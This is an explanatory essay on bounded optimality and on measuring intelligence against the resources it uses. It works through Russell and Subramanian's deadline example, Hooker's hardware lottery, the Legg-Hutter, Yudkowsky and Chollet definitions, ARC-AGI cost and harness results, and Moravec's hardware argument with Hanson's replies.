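Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with three procedures for making the same decision. The quick one takes 2 seconds and scores 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. A program runs one or more of these in sequence. When the deadline arrives, the machine acts on the best result it has, or scores nothing if no procedure has finished. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds.

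Suppose the program runs all three procedures in order. The quick one finishes after 2 seconds and the medium one after 7, while the slow one would finish after 14, which is always too late. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds, which gives a score of 0.2, and a 30% chance of falling later, which gives a score of 0.5. The expected score is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other program does better.

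The same arithmetic gives the scores of all seven sensible programs at three machine speeds. These figures are an extension of the example and do not come from Russell and Subramanian:

| Program | Half speed | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0 | **0.25** | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.21 | **0.455** |
| Quick, medium | 0.12 | **0.25** | 0.375 |
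| Quick, slow | 0.12 | 0.21 | **0.455** |
| Medium, slow | 0 | **0.25** | **0.455** |
| Quick, medium, slow | 0.12 | **0.25** | 0.435 |

On a machine twice as fast, running all three procedures is no longer the best choice. It scores 0.435, while the slow procedure alone scores 0.455, because the slow procedure now finishes after 3.5 seconds and has a 65% chance of beating the deadline. On the original machine, the slow procedure alone was worse than several alternatives. At half the original speed, only programs that start with the quick procedure score anything. The best program therefore depends on the machine, although running the medium procedure and then the slow one is among the best choices at both the original speed and twice that speed.

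Most of the gain in this example comes from the faster machine. Someone who kept running all three procedures would go from 0.25 to 0.435. Switching to a better program would add only another 0.02.

Better software could have produced the same result as the faster machine. If a programmer found a way to run the slow procedure in half the time, it would score 0.455 on the original machine too. But more speed can raise the expected score only to 0.7, even on an infinitely fast machine, because no existing procedure earns more than that. To do better, someone would have to invent a better procedure.

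### Programs that only need a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is a fragile property, since a small change in speed can make a different program the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there is some fixed number k for which

V(l, kM, **E**) ≥ V(l′, M, **E**) for every other program l′,

where kM is the same machine made k times faster, or given k times the memory. In other words, the program may not be the best, but with a machine k times faster it would do at least as well as any program does on the present one. This is the version for average results. The version for worst cases ignores environments below a certain level of complexity.

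In the deadline example, the slow procedure alone scores 0.21 on the original machine and needs a machine only about 9% faster to reach 0.25, so it has the property with k at about 1.09. The quick procedure alone does not have the property for any k, because it would score only 0.2 even on an infinitely fast machine. Russell and Subramanian describe programs with the property as "basically along the right lines".

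The hardware view is plausible for a program that already takes the right approach and needs only a better machine. McCarthy's complaint applies to programs that no increase in speed will fix. When a system performs badly, however, it may be hard to tell which kind of program it is running.

The size of k also matters. Computer scientists have long ignored constant factors when they compare algorithms, and Russell and Subramanian prove that their definition includes the usual one as a special case. But k can be very large, as it is in Levin's search. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that met their definition unless k was enormous.

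They also speculate, without proof, that such designs will stay good across a wide range of machines, except those so small that slight changes in speed would require a different design or so powerful that they can simply calculate the perfect action. If this is true, researchers would not have to start again with each new generation of chips.

### Methods that win because they suit the chips

A single factor k treats a better machine as a faster copy of the same machine, but real machines also differ in which operations they do quickly. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that this has often decided which research ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

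Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change. Most of the field took about another two decades to accept large networks as promising. Hooker blames the delay mostly on the processors of the time. An ordinary processor (CPU) handles varied instructions well, but it must move data to and from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks mainly need huge numbers of simple multiplications that a machine can do in parallel.

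Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games and films, turned out to be good at that. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Each GPU contains many small processors, so the difference in computing power was less than the difference in these counts, but the second machine was still far smaller.

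Moravec and McCarthy could both find support in this story. The algorithms existed for years but achieved little until suitable hardware arrived, which fits the hardware view. But the choice of program mattered too, because the GPUs suited one kind particularly well and would have done much less for others, such as the logic programs that most AI researchers were then writing.

It is hard to prove that hardware made the difference in any particular case. Nobody can test how the research of the 1990s would have gone with GPUs, and Hooker admits there is little evidence about whether a given idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Much larger collections of labelled images also became available at about the same time as the GPUs, so hardware may be only part of the explanation.

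Capsule networks, a design that aimed to help computers recognise objects from unfamiliar angles, offer a more direct comparison. Researchers found in 2019 that these networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips, which suited more conventional networks. Capsule networks may still have been a poor idea, but each experiment to find out cost researchers much more than an experiment on a conventional design.

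More recently, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model starts with noise and refines a whole passage at once. The paper argues that researchers might not find out whether text diffusion is better if it lacks efficient hardware, but does not claim that it is.

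Hardware can also change to suit the methods. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. Getting such chips built is easier for methods that already make money. Hooker reports that a new chip took two to three years and typically $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers preferred to design for established uses.

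Hooker's definition depends on one idea being better than another regardless of the machine. Bounded optimality has no such standard, so the method that gets the best results on the available chips is the best program for those chips. People can see the loss that worries Hooker only when they can choose the machine as well as the program. A different chip running a different program might do better than the present pair, but nobody will discover this by improving only the chip or only the program.

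### The same idea applied to people

Cognitive scientists apply the same reasoning to the human mind and call it resource-rational analysis. They treat the brain as the machine, and mental habits and rules of thumb as its programs. They work out which rule of thumb would serve people best, given the brain's limits, and compare it with what people do.

This can make some apparent mistakes look sensible. The psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that a method that gives inconsistent choices may still be better once the effort of choosing is counted. An essay published by Edge argues that psychologists who compare people with perfect rationality are using the wrong standard. In its example, a pedestrian is in the path of a car, and a decision to pull him out of the way is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

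In the 1990s, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran a simulated contest in which a simple rule of thumb did as well as more sophisticated statistical methods, or better. Das thinks only two explanations are possible. Either the rule was a better way to draw conclusions, or it had useful knowledge about the test environment built into it. A rule that does well because of built-in knowledge may fail where that knowledge doesn't apply.

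Das also suggests that a rule of thumb may be worse than the alternatives at its own task and still belong in the best overall program. The brain has many tasks, and a method that uses little capacity on one leaves more for the rest. This is plausible but hard to test. Unless researchers can independently measure how much capacity a method uses, they can excuse almost any error by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much.

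### Which tasks should count?

The best program depends on the environments **E** and their probabilities, which somebody has to choose. In the example with three procedures, suppose the machine stays the same and the deadline always comes at a known time. The quick procedure is best if the deadline comes after 3 seconds, the medium one if it comes after 6 seconds, and the slow one if it comes after 8 seconds.

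The designer of a machine with a narrow job can collect records of the situations it will face, but no such records exist for a machine that should be able to do almost anything. Das notes that a general agent might not be the best at any of its tasks, because it has to divide its resources among them. How it should divide them depends on how often each task comes up and how much each matters. Two designers who disagree about this will disagree about which program is best, and neither has to be wrong. Bennett objected to Hutter's measure on similar grounds, though in that case the result depended on the choice of a reference computer.

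Das proposes judging programs on the problems they would face if people used them in the real world. This excludes artificial test cases but leaves open how to weigh, for example, medical diagnosis against conversation. Learning makes the problem even harder because, as Russell and Subramanian point out, an agent that learns may change the situations it later meets. They add that little was known about such cases.

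They do have a partial solution when only the time pressure is unknown. Their universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, and so on. In the example, it would run the quick procedure twice and then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, it always has an answer at least as good as the one the best program would have on the original machine. The machine must be twice as fast because the earlier attempts can together take as long as the latest one, and twice as fast again because the real deadline may fall just before the next doubling.

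By the same arithmetic as before, this program would score about 0.55 on the faster machine, where the best possible score is about 0.58. Not knowing the deadline therefore lowers the score only slightly in this case, and extra hardware can make up for it. If there is no deadline but each second that passes makes the result less valuable, the universal program also needs a level at which to stop, much like the "good enough" level in Simon's satisficing. But the construction covers only uncertainty about time, so it doesn't help a designer who is unsure which tasks the machine will have to do.

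### Can anyone find the best program?

The definition guarantees that a best program exists but gives no practical way to find it. Das argues that, for any reasonably complex problem, designing the best program will be extremely hard, and proving that a given program is the best may also be hard.

Russell and Subramanian succeeded in a much smaller space. They simulated a machine that sorts letters by postcode. It could choose among 40 neural networks, and they assumed that slower networks read more accurately. Letters arrived at random intervals, and the machine had to sort or reject each one before the next arrived. If the networks run in order of accuracy, there are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, ways to choose which to run. Russell and Subramanian found a method of choosing in which the work grows only with the square of the number of networks, and 40 squared is 1,600. At the best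 arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the resulting sequence did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

The method was fast because the random arrivals followed a convenient mathematical pattern. For arbitrary patterns, the paper cites a proof that any method limited to looking up the probability of each deadline may need an exponential number of look-ups. Choosing the best order for a few ready-made procedures can therefore be hard, and a general program has far more possible designs.

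Learning can take over part of the designer's work. Suppose training produces procedures that each score within 0.01 of the best possible for their running time, and the designer's estimates of these scores are also accurate to within 0.01. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program is then very likely to score within 0.03 of the best sequence of such procedures, though not necessarily of the best program the machine could run. For some kinds of procedure, the number of training examples needed grows only polynomially.

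Das gives an example in which the task is clear but the best program is not. Mary sees 100 cases one at a time, guesses whether the answer to each is 0 or 1, and learns the right answer after each guess. In theory she should start with a probability for every possible pattern and update all of them each time, but this would take far too much calculation. Many other learning methods need less calculation, but none is clearly the best across different kinds of data, so Mary would not know which to use even if she knew exactly how much computing power she had.

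Bounded optimality moves the hard problem from the agent to its designer. Das thinks this is an improvement, because the designer has to solve the problem only once, while an agent that tried to reason perfectly would face it at every decision. The regress returns in a milder form, since the designer has to decide when to stop looking for a better program.

The designer can also use the definition without finding l<sub>opt</sub>. Das recommends using the best known program, meaning the one that does better than the others on the same machine and the same expected problems, even if a still better program exists. Most engineers already work this way, but they cannot learn from such comparisons how far their best program is from the best possible one. A poor result may mean that the machine is too weak, or only that nobody has yet found the right program for it.

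## Measuring intelligence as results for resources spent

A person and a data centre are harder to compare than two programs running on the same machine, because they differ both in what they achieve and in the resources they use. Some definitions of intelligence ignore those resources. Others divide achievement by them, or require an intelligent system to work with scarce resources.

### A formula without a cost

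Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in Solomonoff's method. The sum covers every environment that a program could describe and that has a bounded reward.

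Suppose a simple game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 1,000. An agent that gets 60% of the possible reward in the simple game adds 0.6 × 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.0006, to its score. A perfect chess player adds only 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>. Legg and Hutter therefore rate Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that, in any environment, records which actions have led to reward.

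These weights are controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to favour simple environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness write that a computer can only approximate the true score, which makes a practical test hard to build.

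The formula has no term for how much calculation the agent does, so a giant lookup table would score as well as a compact program with the same behaviour. Legg and Hutter accept this. AIXI, an agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score.

Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are unavoidable, every real agent already has them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. They think nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

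They still consider efficiency a key goal of AI research, though not part of what intelligence is. Their formula does give a higher score to agents that learn from less data, because an agent that learns quickly misses fewer chances to earn reward.

### Counting bits of optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, did want efficiency in the definition. He began with a measure of results, which he described in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and find what fraction are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Then

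optimisation power = −log<sub>2</sub>(that fraction).

If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes ranks at least as high as the one an agent achieves, that outcome scores 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. One in a million scores about 20 bits. The measure can compare agents with different goals because it uses each agent's own ranking of outcomes. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate it exactly for most real problems.

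A rare outcome can be easy to produce. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, gave the example of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song counts as fewer bits, because many more strings qualify, but takes much more work. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy only to someone who sees the pattern. It would be harder than the song for someone who could only submit random strings and be told "yes" or "no".

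The number of bits also doesn't measure how long the search took. Someone who guesses at random will hit a one-in-1,024 target after about 1,024 tries on average, so 10 bits achieved this way show no skill. Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, and suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

### Why a single ratio misleads

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense. Yudkowsky conceded that the method was naive, giving the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion floating-point operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the 80-bit mind probably has the better design.

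Dividing results by resources can favour the weaker agent. Suppose one agent achieves 10 bits with 10 units of compute, and another achieves 20 bits with 100 units. The first gets 1 bit per unit and the second only 0.2. But the second hits a target about a thousand times smaller, which the first may never hit however much compute it uses.

Dividing bits by resources spent tends to penalise agents for attempting harder problems, as a comparison with random guessing shows. If each guess uses one unit, a guesser needs about a thousand units to achieve 10 bits and about a million to achieve 20. The frugal agent therefore uses about a hundredth of the units that guessing would need, and the strong agent about a ten-thousandth. Going from 10 bits to 20 only doubles an agent's result, but it multiplies the units needed for guessing by 1,024.

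Hanson suggested using what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output for each combination of inputs. With one input, this is a curve of performance against cost. The two agents might have these results, which are invented for illustration:

| Budget | Frugal agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| 100 units | 12 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 units | 12 bits | 30 bits |

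The frugal agent is better on the smallest budget and the strong agent is better on the others, just as which program is boundedly optimal depends on the machine. If one agent's curve were higher at every budget, that agent would be better, and nobody would need to decide how many bits a unit of compute is worth. Yudkowsky similarly thought he might have to settle for a partial ranking, in which an agent counts as more intelligent if it does better with the same resources.

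A curve is harder to draw when an agent uses several resources. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that would rather have two units of processing than one unit of memory. An observer cannot tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind is twice as bad at using processing. Market prices can convert both resources into money, but then a price change moves the curve even if the mind stays the same.

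### Shortage as a condition of intelligence

Computer scientist Pei Wang's definition of intelligence requires a system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he explains that the system's hardware is finite and that new tasks can arrive at any time, with their own deadlines. The system must also accept information that conflicts with what it already has.

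Most software does not work like this. If you save a file to a full disk, you have to decide what to delete. An algorithm that needs three seconds to solve a problem gives you no answer after two seconds and no better answer after four. Such a program has limited resources, but it only handles tasks for which they are sufficient. Wang's condition therefore excludes even a perfectly programmed pocket calculator.

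He rejects Legg and Hutter's argument because he thinks limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties. A limited system doesn't necessarily become more like AIXI as it gets more resources, so AIXI may be a poor standard for judging it. Russell and Subramanian's deadline example gives this some support. The slow procedure, which was best on a fast machine, scored nothing on a machine a quarter as fast.

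Wang says that once people have an algorithm for a problem and a computer that can run it, solving the problem takes only computation and no intelligence. An odd consequence of his definition is that more hardware could make intelligence unnecessary for a task without making any machine more intelligent. But Moravec could have accepted this definition and still predicted that faster computers would do everything for which people need intelligence, so it doesn't refute the hardware view.

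### Learning a lot from a little

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can "buy" skill at any particular task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. For each task, his formula calculates roughly

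value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

It averages the result over the different ways training might go, and then over all the tasks in a chosen range. Chollet measures three of the terms against the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- Priors are the share of that program which the system's starting state already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training.
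- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that is still missing if you have the system's starting state and the simplest program that gets all the training examples right.

Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. A system starts with 200 of those bits and receives 300 relevant bits in training, so its priors are 0.2 and its experience is 0.3. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, the last part of the formula is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slower learner with the same starting knowledge might need 800 relevant bits in training, many of them repeated, to reach the same skill. Its result would be 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, so by this formula it would be half as intelligent on this task.

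These quantities measure information and leave out how much calculation a system does. A system that tested a trillion programs to learn a rule from three examples would score as well as one that found the rule immediately from the same examples. Solomonoff's method is an extreme case, since it needs very little data but more calculation than any computer could do. Chollet says researchers could add efficiency in compute, time, energy and risk to the definition. Without these additions, his definition supports the claim that intelligence is efficient learning, but not that it is efficient use of computing power.

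Chollet treats building an intelligent system as an optimisation problem, in which designers would try to maximise a computable approximation of his formula. To avoid the problem with ratios, he would compare systems only at a skill level that all of them can reach, and count how much experience each one needed. A comparison at 20 bits would exclude the frugal agent, because it cannot reach that level.

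He does not present this as the only correct definition. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence.

### Scores and costs on ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a test to go with his definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns one grid into the other. The test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. Every task has its own rule, so practice should not help much.

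Language models did badly at first. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 tasks that were not public. It ran the model at two levels of compute:

| Samples per task | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
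|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

Giving the same model about 172 times as much compute raised its score by 12 percentage points but cut its points per dollar by a factor of about 150. The extra samples cost about $453,000, or roughly $38,000 for each additional task solved, whereas ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task. ARC Prize now requires a measure of efficiency, such as cost, with every score.

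ARC Prize concluded that "architecture is everything", arguing that no amount of extra compute would have produced these results from GPT-4. But o3 also did better when it was given more compute and its software stayed the same. ARC Prize guesses that o3 works by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, which would need a lot of compute. OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the test. ARC Prize later explained that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

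Dollar costs can also mislead, because the same computation can be priced differently. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gave $6,677 as the cost of running o3 at its cheaper setting on 400 public tasks. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for the same run. The run used 111 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), so these totals imply prices of about $60 and $600 per million tokens. At the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize uses for its other o3 results, the run would cost about $8,900.

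Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 a task (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*). It beat o3's best score at less than one eight-thousandth of o3's listed cost, and at about a tenth of what ARC Prize paid people per task. Better algorithms may explain much of the fall in cost, but cheaper chips and changes in companies' prices also affect the figure.

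ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each reasoning model's results as a line of connected points, one for each level of reasoning. The lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases. They show how well a model does on a small budget and how much it gains from a larger one.

### The same model in different software

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, uses games instead of grids. An AI agent gets no instructions and has to explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and goals, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

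A model plays the game through software called a harness, which passes information between the two and controls what the model can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the Standard harness and 99.9% for $19,000 with the Provider Adapter.

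The Provider Adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost, so it was better however one weighs score against cost. The choice of harness also mattered more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

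OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the settings, which retain reasoning and condense conversations. With them, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

These results are strong evidence that software can greatly improve what a trained model does and cut the inference compute it needs, but much weaker evidence against the hardware view. Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, and neither run's cost includes the training that produced them. Nobody has shown that a small model trained with little compute would score 99.9% in the same adapter. Part of the saving also comes from keeping calculated results that the Standard harness discards, so the adapter makes better use of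 compute but does not replace it.

The two scores do not show progress over time either, because both come from the same model. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the comparison is unfair because ARC Prize measured Sol's score in the Standard harness. The adapter is also specific to OpenAI, and a gain on these games may not carry over to other work.

### Examples, ancestors and training runs

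Chollet reports that a typical person can solve most of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks without practice, from about three examples each. Language models now do this too, but only after training on trillions of data points. A fair comparison would have to include that training and the years of experience a person brings to the test.

Chollet left language and learned symbols out of his test to limit the advantage of earlier experience. The tasks assume only the knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that he thinks people are born with. He would not use the test to compare people with a machine that had much more built-in knowledge than this. Developers do not restrict the training of language models in this way, so a model's high score may reflect broad knowledge as well as efficient learning.

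ARC-AGI-3 measures learning more directly, because an agent has to act to find out how a game works. ARC Prize found that on 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested, partly by summarising each game as a short set of logical rules. Astra therefore seems to need less experience within the games than most people do, but the test doesn't measure how much data it needed beforehand.

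Evolution gives people a head start, whose size depends on whether one counts only the inborn knowledge or also the search that found it. Chollet thinks the knowledge is fairly small, since natural selection can pass on only facts that affect survival and stay true for a very long time. The search, however, was enormous. Yudkowsky says that human engineers would produce far better designs than biology if they had 3.85 billion years and could run 10<sup>44</sup> experiments. He wants a definition of intelligence that counts resources, partly so that natural selection does not come out as intelligent as people.

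The cost of each answer from a trained model depends partly on how many answers the training cost is spread over. If training cost $100 million and the model answered ten billion questions, training would add one cent to the cost of each answer. If it answered only a million, training would add $100. A customer choosing between finished models can ignore this and compare prices per task, but someone who wants to know whether compute limits building intelligent machines has to include the compute used for training and experiments, because the finished model would not exist without it.

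### Energy

Brains use orders of magnitude less power than the most capable AI models for comparable intelligence, according to *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025). The paper's measure divides a system's power use by its weighted score on a set of tasks, so lower is better.

Perrier starts from a law of physics, Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Real machines use F times as much, where F is large and depends on the hardware. Perrier also assumes that intelligence can be at most α times the number of irreversible operations, such as erasures, that a system carries out. The minimum power per unit of intelligence, in watts, is then proportional to F ÷ α.

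Energy can be saved in two ways: better hardware lowers F, for instance by moving data less, and better algorithms raise α by getting more out of each operation. A tenfold improvement in either has the same effect on the limit. But this result assumes a link between intelligence and irreversible operations, and Perrier admits it is unclear how far that link holds.

Power also differs from energy. A computer that draws 1,000 watts and finishes a task in ten seconds uses 10,000 joules. A brain, commonly estimated to draw 20 watts, uses 12,000 joules if it takes ten minutes on the same task. The brain therefore uses slightly more energy, despite drawing a fiftieth of the power. Because Perrier's measure is a ratio, it can give a high score to a weak system that uses few resources, as bits per unit of compute can.

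### Are efficiency and intelligence different things?

Legg and Hutter give a good argument that intelligence and efficiency are separate, just as a car's speed is separate from its fuel economy. They imagine a rat that can do everything a person can do. If intelligence were ability divided by brain size, the rat would be far more intelligent than the person. Most people would probably call the two equally intelligent and say that the rat had the more efficient brain.

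The example of Bill Gates's ten billion dollars suggests the opposite, since the money lets you achieve more without making you more intelligent. The two examples are compatible if money counts as a resource outside the agent and a brain counts as part of it. An agent's intelligence would then depend on what it achieves with a given amount of outside resources, however large its brain is.

That line is hard to draw for AI. A rented data centre could count as part of a machine's brain or as an outside resource, like the ten billion dollars. Legg and Hutter's approach would rate o3 taking 1,024 samples per task as more intelligent than o3 taking six, if it did better across enough environments. Someone who counts compute as an outside resource would say that the two were equally intelligent and one had more resources.

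If intelligence means results per unit of compute, adding more computers will usually lower it, because results tend to grow more slowly than compute. The hardware view would then be false by definition, whatever the bigger machines could do. To test that view, researchers need to measure ability and compute separately and see how much ability rises when only compute increases.

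## The argument that hardware decides

For decades, the main argument for the hardware view was that machines would become intelligent once they could calculate as fast as a brain. Since 2020, supporters have also been able to cite experiments in which language models improve predictably as their training compute grows. The older argument requires an estimate of how fast a brain calculates, and Moravec made the best-known one.

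### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain. Each signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. To match the retina, a computer would therefore need

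1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second, for the whole brain.

Moravec looked for support in chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat in 1997, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two about equal. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction. If Kasparov could use only a thousandth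 of his brain for chess, the same match would imply a brain of 3 billion MIPS.

In 1998 the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec didn't expect anyone to spend that much on imitating one person, so he estimated when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000. If prices kept falling as they had, that would happen in the 2020s.

Moravec's calculation also assumes very efficient software. It allows each neuron only about 1,000 instructions a second, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. The figure is for programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each one.

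### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec also claimed that AI improves at the same pace as the computers its researchers use. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers' machines stayed at about 1 MIPS because they spent their modest funding on cheaper machines for more people. After 1990 the power available to each AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs began to recognise continuous speech, and robots began to drive across country. Chess programs had improved throughout, and chess was one of the few areas in which companies had lent researchers their largest computers.

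Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computer was supposed to set this pace. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that.

Moravec answered that moving the equipment from 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have given that 1% a hundred times as much computing power. With power doubling every year, this would have put them about seven years ahead. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that the plan would still make sense by Moravec's logic, because a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers would give each of them ten times as much funding.

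Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in such extreme cases, but he still considered computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time. A few days later he worked out a simple model, which assumed that a researcher and a 100-MIPS computer each cost $100,000 a year, that the price of computing halves every year, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS.

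| Researchers | Computing power for each | Hardware is sufficient in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 MIPS | year 20 |
| 500 | 200 MIPS | year 19 |
| 125 | 800 MIPS | year 17 |
| 10 | 10,000 MIPS | year 14 |

The powers in the table are for the first year. Firing 990 of the 1,000 researchers brings the hardware forward by six years, but the ten who remain must also find the right program by then. Moravec doubted that they could, because many discoveries depend on luck and, he wrote, "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

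Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked a production function, here a formula for how many successful attempts a given number of researchers make with a given amount of computing power. Without it, nobody can say which row of the table is best. If large teams had no drawbacks, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

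Moravec's answer weakens the claim that hardware decides. In his model, progress requires both fast machines and many attempts at finding the program, and he could not say how many. His answer leaves the claim that hardware is the bottleneck at a particular time, which is easier to defend.

Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples might show only that faster machines help in fields where speed is the limit. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought processor speed limited progress there, and had chosen problems that seemed to depend on the knowledge in their programs. Moravec replied that most human skill is unconscious and requires both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, but he did not say why faster machines should help anyone collect that knowledge. Training on large collections of text has since partly answered this question,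 because it uses compute to extract knowledge that people once expected to enter by hand.

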